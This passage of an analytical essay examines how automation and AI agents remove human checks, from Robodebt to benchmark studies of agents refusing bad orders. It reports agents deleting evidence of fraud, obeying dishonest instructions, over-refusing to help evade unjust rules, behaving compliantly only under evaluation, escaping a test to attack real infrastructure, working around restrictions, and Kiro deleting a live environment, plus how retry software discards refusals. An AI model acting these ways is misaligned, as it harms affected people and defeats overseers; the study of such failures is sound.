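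In their model, workers deal with common problems and refer unusual ones to a manager. If a manager can answer 40 questions a day and each worker asks four, one manager can support ten workers. An information tool that lets workers solve more problems themselves might cut the questions to two each, so the manager could support 20. A communication tool might let the manager answer 80 questions a day, but workers will ask more once asking is easy. If they ask eight each, the manager can still support only ten. Information tools should therefore push decisions down and reduce the need for managers. Communication tools should pull decisions up, and could raise or lower the number of managers.

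Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing plants in America and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over hiring, investment and new products where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that puts orders, stocks and finances into one system. They had less freedom where the firm had an internal data network. Each effect was about 0.19 of a standard deviation, so a firm that installed both would show roughly no change. That may be why earlier studies of "computerisation" contradicted one another.

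Both kinds of tool can remove a check. Each question to a manager gives a second person a chance to look at something odd, and information tools halve those chances in the example above. Communication tools increase them, but make the person on the spot wait for instructions, as the ambassador does. The study measured who decides but not who refuses, so it can't show how many bad decisions either change let through.

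### What AI has done to management layers so far

Press reports of AI cutting out middle managers are common. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies removing layers. Fortune (2026) repeats a 2024 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that one business in five would use AI to streamline its layers. Company announcements of leaner structures are partly aimed at shareholders, and Gartner's figure is a forecast, not a measurement. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating such reports as causal evidence, because growth, restructuring and the state of the economy also change the number of layers.

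The measured effects are smaller. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online résumés to track which jobs people were promoted into and out of, and so worked out the number of layers in more than 3,100 American public companies. The average company had ten. Firms that advertised for more AI staff later had fewer layers than before. This held for all four measures of AI adoption, but the result is significant only at the 10% level. The data run from 2016 to 2023, so they mostly cover prediction software and do not cover the AI agents of 2026.

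Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI from the beginning with other start-ups of the same age and industry. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller, had about 15% fewer managers as a share of staff and were half a seniority level flatter. These findings don't show established companies dismissing anyone. The AI start-ups never had the extra managers or whatever checks those managers would have provided.

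Some evidence suggests that the job losses are among junior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment stayed largely unchanged. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, report almost the reverse, with entry-level headcount rising 12% at the firms that spent most on AI. They work for Ramp, which sells payment services, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. The studies also identify adopters differently. The first uses job advertisements and the second uses spending, and firms that spend heavily on anything may have already been about to grow.

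If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, companies are losing people like the payments clerk before people like the supervisor. They are also losing future supervisors who would have first learned the work by hand.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution about cutting managers early. In its model, the number of workers per manager first falls as generative AI improves and rises only later. In most of the cases it considers, early tools lead less-skilled workers to refer more problems upwards, so a firm that has already removed its managers has nobody to deal with them.

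None of these studies counted refusals. The nearest thing to evidence is Ewens and Giroud's finding that companies with more layers have steadier share prices and operations, as well as higher overheads. This pattern would be expected if the extra managers stopped some bad decisions, but also if stable companies can afford more managers.

### From the caseworker to the system designer

Public agencies leave better records than companies because citizens can appeal and parliaments can order inquiries. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis describe how computers affect officials' judgement, using Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They distinguish three kinds of agency.

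In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen or reads the file, decides which facts matter and applies the rule. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case by filling in fields, but the software limits the possible answers. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases by itself. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

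Discretion remains at the third stage because rules still leave things open. Somebody has to decide what counts as income, which database to trust and what should happen if a field is empty. Caseworkers settle such questions one case at a time and may settle them differently from each other, whereas a system designer, like the programmer who set the payments office's £500,000 limit, settles them once for everybody and may not think of it as a legal decision. Bovens and Zouridis worried that courts and legislatures don't supervise these choices the way they supervise officials.

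In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the designer gains real authority, while the official named on the letter may keep formal authority. The discretion the agency loses is harder to see afterwards. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) cites a study of Dutch subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar, in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An agency that relied on those records to specify a replacement would leave that discretion out.

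Some scholars dispute that computers shrink officials' discretion, and think better information helps officials exercise it. Goldsmith and Yang describe this view and conclude that the effect depends on the task. Their examples include SALER, a system in Valencia that looks for irregularities in public contracts. It raises alerts, which civil servants can interpret or override.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an agency removing caseworkers' judgement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

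Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax office records show what an employer paid someone over a longer period, usually a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years to look for people who had under-reported their earnings, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate.

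In July 2015 the department began treating it as close to proof. Staff did this at first by following a new procedure, and the work moved to an online system in 2016.

| Step | Before the scheme | Under the online system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, out of some 300,000 | The system started as many as 20,000 reviews a week |
| Finding out fortnightly earnings | An officer asked the recipient and could require payslips from the employer | The recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier |
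| If the payslips were missing | The officer could keep looking, and used an average only as a last resort | The software divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights |
| Raising a debt | An officer decided | The debt followed unless the recipient corrected the figures |

The averaging caused the error. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits from January to June. If the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, so the system calculates a debt. A quick look at a payslip would show that she had reported her income correctly.

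The software also changed what happened when payslips were missing. The officer's case used to stay unfinished, but now the recipient was assigned a debt. Recipients who had moved house might never see the letter, and their failure to reply still counted against them. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the right to object belonged to the target of the decision instead of an official.

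The old officers' check was partly a by-product of their work, since many false debts would have ended when an officer found out what had happened in each fortnight. They also worked slowly, which limited how many mistakes they could make.

In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back a total of about A$751 million. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing such debts.

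### Who objected, and why the scheme continued

In late 2014, policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law on benefits, opposed the proposal, and one of the department's lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with that law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later promised savings of more than A$1 billion, didn't mention averaging, and indicated that no new legislation was necessary.

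This was a staff check, so the lawyer could only advise. Once the description of the scheme had changed, the earlier advice no longer seemed to apply, and nobody who could stop the scheme insisted on finding out whether the calculation had changed too.

People who did the work later objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with long experience of the old method, saw that the new one was producing false debts. It often counted income twice when a recipient had reported an employer's trading name and the tax office held its company name. A person would notice that the two were the same business. Taylor raised the problems with her managers and in early 2017 wrote to the head of the department. She received replies, but the scheme continued.

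Under the old method, an officer who doubted a debt could hold it up by asking for a payslip. Taylor could only report that the system was wrong and hope that somebody senior would act. Meanwhile, the system kept raising debts without her involvement. She also had to persuade people who had promised the savings.

Checks outside the department did no better for a long time. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and did so again in four more cases. The department didn't appeal. Decisions at that level were unpublished and bound nobody else, so each ruling cancelled one person's debt but didn't stop the department from using the method. In 2018 a law firm hired by the department concluded that the method was unlawful, but its advice stayed in draft.

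The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. By then the Solicitor-General had advised against its position and Deanna Amato had taken her case to the Federal Court. Newspapers had carried many complaints since the first Christmas of the online system, so the loss of the check had been public knowledge for nearly three years. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

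Automation was only partly to blame. Some staff applied the method by hand in 2015, and it was unlawful then too. Ministers and senior officials wanted the money, and they might have ordered a thousand caseworkers to do the averaging. But they would have had to hire and train those people. Each one might have objected, as Colleen Taylor did, or at least would have been a possible witness. The arithmetic was simple enough for a pocket calculator, so it required no advance in AI.

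### What caseworkers get wrong

The old caseworker was an imperfect check, because people with discretion can decide similar cases very differently. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American asylum decisions and found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Those judges had more training and supervision than most caseworkers have.

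Discretion can also be biased in a consistent direction. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida invented files that varied the client's apparent race and past conduct. A mark against the client, such as an earlier penalty, made the managers more likely to recommend cutting off benefits if the client seemed to be Black or Latina, but not if she seemed to be white. Administrative records confirmed the pattern for Black clients, but the results for Latinas were mixed. Software with a fixed rule would at least treat the same file the same way, and an auditor could test this by running the file twice.

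Caseworkers don't reliably stop unlawful instructions either. In 2023 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on a separate practice called income apportionment. From at least 2003 until 2020, Centrelink staff spread the earnings on a payslip across benefit fortnights in a way the law didn't allow. Because they all worked from the same guidance, they made the same error, and thousands of separate human decisions provided almost no protection.

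The argument for keeping caseworkers is therefore strongest where their differences are useful. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) takes up the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's view that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that some of them will question instructions or blow the whistle. The same variety produced the two judges in Miami. An agency can get some of the benefit for less money if software finds the cases and applies the clear rules, but a person must see the underlying evidence before the agency takes anyone's money. For Robodebt that evidence was a payslip. Obtaining one for every case would have kept the number of reviews far below 20,000 a week and eliminated the promised savings.

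## Do AI agents refuse orders that people would refuse?

Robodebt's software couldn't object to averaging people's incomes, because it only did arithmetic. An AI agent built on a language model reads its orders, can often work out what they are for, and can refuse to carry them out. Replacing a clerk with an agent therefore doesn't have to remove the power to refuse. The most direct way to find out whether the agent would refuse as often as the clerk is to give people and models the same order.

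### The same order for people and machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to compare how language models and people carry out the same instructions. In the first, participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for each reported one, two cents for each two and so on, so the most dishonest report was ten sixes. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report on their behalf, then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who earned money by following them. In the second task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, with zero being the most dishonest declaration.

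People carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Both groups nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. The gap remained when people received die-roll instructions written for machines and the models received those written for people, so differences in wording don't explain it.

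The gap between people and models would widen in a chain of command. If two people each let through 40% of dishonest orders and judge independently, 16% get past both. If two models each let through 95%, about 90% get past both, and more if the models' errors are correlated, as they probably are.

The human figures may overstate how often real subordinates would refuse. The participants were anonymous, took part online and lost only a few cents by refusing, whereas an employee might lose a job.

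Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed the behaviour of GPT-4, the oldest model, but the other three still mostly cheated in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of each user's instructions. Such a ban, like Citigroup's hard limits, works only if someone has foreseen the problem.

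Delegating to a machine also changed what people asked for. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit. The dial let them get dishonest reports without asking for them. A human agent told to favour profit might ask whether that means lying, and the boss would then have to say yes or back down.

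The four models in this comparison (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents. But few later tests include people, so this is still the clearest comparison between people and AI agents.

### Criminal and oppressive orders

*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, does have a human baseline. It covers routine corporate tasks, such as editing documents or trading shares, that become unlawful because of circumstances such as a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing. The order to pay the builder was similar because it looked routine in itself.

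The best models consistently did the lawful jobs and refused the unlawful ones, though results varied substantially between models and scenarios. Models that reason before answering performed better, and models performed better as agents than in chat. Some models refused too many lawful requests.

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 requests that few people would defend, such as helping with mass surveillance or strategic disinformation. When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always resisted and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did, while Grok 4 complied about half the time and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly 80% of the time. AI judges scored the responses, and Hall had not yet compared a sample of their scores with human ratings.

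Hall's test found that refusal weakened when a request's purpose was not explicit. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later found the same in a test of 15 models. People in the middle of a chain often don't know an order's purpose either, but some of them can ask, as Colonel Kim did in Seoul. An agent that asked would be a better check than one that refuses only when the purpose is stated. But many requests are ambiguous even in context. Hall points out that a government's request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression.

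In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) simulated an order to cover up a crime. An AI agent monitored staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive and then sent a message saying he was hurt and needed help. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau and Fung ran the simulation ten times on each of 16 models.

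Agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of these, the agent's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fraud or violence, so most of the failures were not due to misunderstanding. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large, complied in every run, while o3, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude never did. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 come from the same company, so an office that updates its model may gain or lose a check without changing anything else.

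Eleven of the 16 models either complied in every run or refused in every run. People are much less uniform, and in most versions of Milgram's experiment some participants obeyed to the end while others stopped. If an organisation fills ten posts with copies of one model, all ten may therefore refuse an order or all ten may comply, whereas ten people would probably be divided.

### A refusal in the wrong format

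In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) adapted Milgram's procedure for 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A program played the experimenter and the learner from a script, and the model played the teacher, who had 12 buttons for shocks of increasing strength. The experimenter could insist up to five times before a further refusal ended the trial. The researchers ran eight versions, 30 times per model.

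The paper's title suggests worse behaviour than its tables show. Of the 11 models, all but Kimi K2.5 pressed the last button at least once, but they did so in only 800 of the 2,640 trials, or 30%. Three small models account for more than three-quarters of those 800 trials. In the version closest to Milgram's, the models went to the end about 20% of the time, less than half the pooled human rate.

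The program's handling of refusals is more worrying than the headline rate. A model had to begin its reply with one fixed word to press the button or another to refuse. The program discarded replies in any other format and asked again. Some models apparently refused in ordinary sentences, had those refusals discarded, and complied on a later attempt. Between a third and three-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's replies were in the wrong format, depending on the version. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe most such replies were refusals, but they haven't confirmed this.

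Software often retries when it can't read an answer. This is sensible for most tasks, but it can override a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a bad order nine times in ten, always in the wrong format, and the software asks up to ten times. If each attempt is independent, the order goes through about 65% of the time, and the log shows an approval after some formatting errors. Like the specification that left out the clerk's phone call, this removes a veto without anyone deciding to. Pihlakas and Dagohoy counted a trial as a refusal after too many unreadable replies in a row, and a company could similarly send such cases to a person.

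They also found that models complied more when the program deleted their earlier comments and kept only a record of their button presses. DeepSeek-V3 reached the last button in 66 of 120 trials without its comments and in 8 of 120 with them. Developers often trim an agent's history to save money, and they may make the agent more obedient if they delete the doubts it expressed but keep its actions.

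### When the law and the boss disagree

An agent in an office usually has more than one set of instructions. The legal department may tell it to follow a regulation while a manager tells it to save money. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models in this position. Each acted as a purchasing assistant and had to recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and the certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others.

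When the regulation was worded as a requirement with no mention of fines, 10 of the 12 models always chose a certified supplier. Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These figures count some permitted choices of a cheap supplier as noncompliance, because one wording told the agent that certification wasn't mandatory. Mentioning a small, rarely enforced fine often reduced compliance. With the regulation still worded as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because it treated the fine as a price.

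Pressure from inside the company lowered compliance more. In a version that only informed the agent of the regulation, a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs had a similar effect on several models. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Urgency, which armies and banks gave as a reason for removing human checks, also disabled the automated checks in this test.

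In about 96% of the violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so a reviewer who read the reasoning could have caught most of them. When simply asked to double-check, the agent usually kept compliant answers and often changed non-compliant ones. A supervisor's vague query might therefore still help, if someone has time to make it.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on ordinary requests that they could carry out in ways that were either legal or illegal under EU law. The models acted legally in 38% to 55% of runs. Adding the relevant legislation to one model's instructions made little difference.

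In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) gave newer models instructions they could not follow in the circumstances without breaking EU law, such as upselling to a confused elderly customer. On average, the agents stayed within the law in 31% of runs. Adding the legal text, worked examples of violations and an instruction to comply raised the average to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

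A commenter on the post called the title misleading because the agents had been told to do the illegal things and hadn't broken the law on their own initiative. This is a fair criticism of the title, but the instructions make the test more relevant to a chain of command, where the trouble usually starts with an order. Another commenter replied that a company's legal and marketing departments could easily give an agent contradictory instructions. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when his two experimenters disagreed, whereas the agents more often carried on.

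### The newest models

The leading models did much better in the most recent broad test. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026), Wu, Pappu and colleagues tested 19 models in small teams. In some tasks, a teammate repeatedly pressed the model to take an unsafe shortcut. In others, a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along with it, or the model took over work in which a weaker model had cheated or left a false record. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tests each one passed.

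| Model | Resists unsafe pressure | Reports misconduct | Checks and repairs inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 100 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 100 | 64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 94 | 98 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 86 | 87 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 69 | 82 | 57 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 59 | 38 | 7 |

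The benchmark has no human scores, so it can't show that the leading models refuse more reliably than people would. But 93% is a higher refusal rate than people had in either of Köbis and colleagues' tasks, or in most versions of Milgram's experiment. When orders are clearly dangerous or dishonest, the best agents of late 2026 may well be more likely to refuse than the average clerk, though the cheaper models that many offices would choose often aren't.

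The last column matters for anyone who wants to use agents as checkers, because an intermediary mostly handles other people's work, and problems in that work aren't labelled as pressure or misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 reported every case of misconduct it was asked to join, but it dealt properly with bad work it had inherited only 64% of the time.

Models that were firm about safety were not firm in general. When a colleague in a negotiation pressed for a poorer deal and threatened to leave, the leading models accepted the weaker offer in 81% of runs, although the resulting deals kept most of the available value. In larger teams, models that had stood up to one difficult teammate approved more unsafe actions when several pressed them, and they sometimes missed misconduct because they hadn't inspected everything.

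### Rules that deserve to be broken

A good official sometimes bends a rule. Many people would want a housing officer to overlook a form that arrived a day late because the applicant was in hospital. A model that always enforces the rule would prevent this leniency as well as corruption.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 model configurations from seven families on 1,290 invented requests. In most of them, a user wanted help getting around a rule that was unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or subject to a justified exception. The rules included a housing policy that discriminated against families and a workplace rule that an employer had changed retroactively. Models declined to help 75.4% of the time. They still declined 59.6% of the time when the request didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands.

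The refusal figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint, which may sometimes be better advice than breaking the rule. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed but still declined. Models did distinguish between good and bad rules to some extent, helping with about 25% of requests to evade bad rules and only 4% of requests to evade good ones.

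Hall's test included several of the same models, and comparing the two sets of results shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough. GPT-5.4 resisted every direct authoritarian request in Hall's test but helped with only about 10% of requests to get round bad rules. Grok 4 complied with half of Hall's direct requests and helped to evade 58% of the bad rules, but it also helped to evade a third of the good ones. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, though no model often helped to evade bad rules while rarely helping to evade good ones.

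The study did not test human officials, some of whom would also have refused. But officials differ, so a citizen turned away by one may find another who is more lenient. Another copy of the same agent will probably give the same answer.

### From the test to the office

A refusal rate describes a model's behaviour in a particular set of scenarios. Nobody knows how closely those scenarios match the bad orders a real office receives, so the rate is not the share of bad orders that the model would stop at work. Results for gpt-oss-120b show how much the choice of test matters. The model looked very law-abiding in one test, choosing a certified supplier in at least 96% of runs in the four conditions that Okamoto and colleagues highlight. But it went to the last shock in a quarter of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's trials, and it reported misconduct in 38% of Wu and colleagues' tests.

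Small samples add to the uncertainty. Ren and colleagues calculate that a model which never complies in ten trials could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 28%. The same caution applies to the four models that never deleted evidence in Rivasseau and Fung's tests. In an office that handles thousands of orders a day, even a 2% failure rate could matter, particularly if someone whose order is refused can send it again.

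Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls one version of this "performative compliance", in which an agent looks law-abiding during evaluation but behaves differently once oversight weakens. Okamoto and colleagues set their test in an ordinary-looking workplace chat to make this less likely. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, pressing the shock button because it can tell that nobody is being hurt. Some of Milgram's participants also seem to have thought that nobody was being hurt.

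Agents can cause harm even when nobody has given them a harmful order to refuse. Wu and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other. They then joined an attack on the real infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". Giving a single agent a harmful instruction to see whether it refuses would not have revealed that inclination.

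Failures in tests are easier to interpret than successes. An office has good reason not to put a model in charge of records if it deletes evidence ten times out of ten. But if the model refuses every time, the office still has to find out what happens with its own instructions, deadlines and retry software. It could plant false orders, as it might to test human checkers, and count how many result in a payment. Counting only the model's refusals would miss any that the software had discarded.

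## What happens to approval when AI agents do the work, and can rules bring it back?

An agent can refuse only the orders it receives. But it also chooses its own steps while carrying out a harmless order, and the usual protection against a bad step is to require a person's approval. In December 2025 that protection failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### Kiro and the missing second approval

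In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need anyone else's approval.

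Amazon disputes this account. It blames a misconfigured role, the set of permissions the engineer was working under, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

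The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there were at least two outages, and The Decoder reports that the other involved Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder also reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and the company's emailed statement mentions safeguards introduced "following these events". Perhaps there was a second incident, but not in a service that AWS sells.

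In the Financial Times's version, one credential covered two approvals, as it does when the supervisor in the payments office gives the checker a password. The engineer asked for a repair, the agent chose and made the change, and AWS's systems treated every step as the work of one authorised person. The agent also replaced the person who would have carried out the repair. An engineer doing it by hand would have had to type the command to delete the environment, and might have stopped to ask what depended on it.

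Amazon's version is closer to a case where a decision was moved into code. Whoever set up the role had already decided, presumably by mistake, that anyone using it could delete the environment alone.

Both versions can be true, since the agent attempted a deletion that the role made possible. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but it is harder to say whether a person would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published the figures.

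Neither version suggests that anyone decided to drop the second approval. The loss became apparent when the service went down, and AWS then made peer review mandatory for "production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It is also unclear what the peer reviews, since a colleague who approves an engineer's access to a live system hasn't necessarily approved what the engineer's agent later deletes there.

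Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a person made the decision but relied on the agent's information, and a second engineer who consulted the same agent or wiki would probably have agreed.

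It isn't clear whether Amazon responded by adding a check. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. In a public statement that Fortune quoted, Amazon said its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". That diagnosis suggests limiting how much any one change can affect, which wouldn't depend on a reviewer paying attention.

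### How often people say yes

The best public data on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it waits for the user to approve a prompt before running a command that might do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) takes over the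 approvals. The published results were as follows.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. A person reviewing the commands it let through would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones. If human mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16. Commands that look harmless to the classifier apparently tend to look harmless to people too.

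Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. AI companies had already described this approval fatigue.

Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but some of those blocks were presumably correct.

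A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Actions that look safe now run without a person's approval, and the software returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made this change openly and published its reasons, unlike most of the removals of approval steps in banks and armies.

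The real-world evidence for it is weaker than the experimental evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which would include a change like Kiro's. The classifier has caught similar problems inside Anthropic. When someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped the action.

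Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some plan rejections are surely matters of taste. But a plan is one readable document, and users see it while changing course is still easy, so it may be a better place for a person's veto than a command late in a long series.

### From approving steps to receiving results

Google's figures suggest that people remain involved in most of its programming. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share was 25% in October 2024 and that human developers review the code it writes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, finds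 that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

The 88% figure measures help rather than permission. The other 12% of changes may still have needed someone's approval before taking effect, and a developer who steered an agent closely at the start may have barely read its final code.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A researcher who delegates such a task may see only the result, without the hours of work in which they could have noticed something odd, though a careful researcher can still reject the result.

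People who review only an agent's results depend on the agent to stop when it meets a barrier. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases where Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### What Article 14 requires

Companies can restore approval themselves, as AWS did, and lawmakers have tried to require it. The most ambitious attempt is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and some police work. Ordinary coding agents are not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not have covered Kiro.

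The company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

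Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

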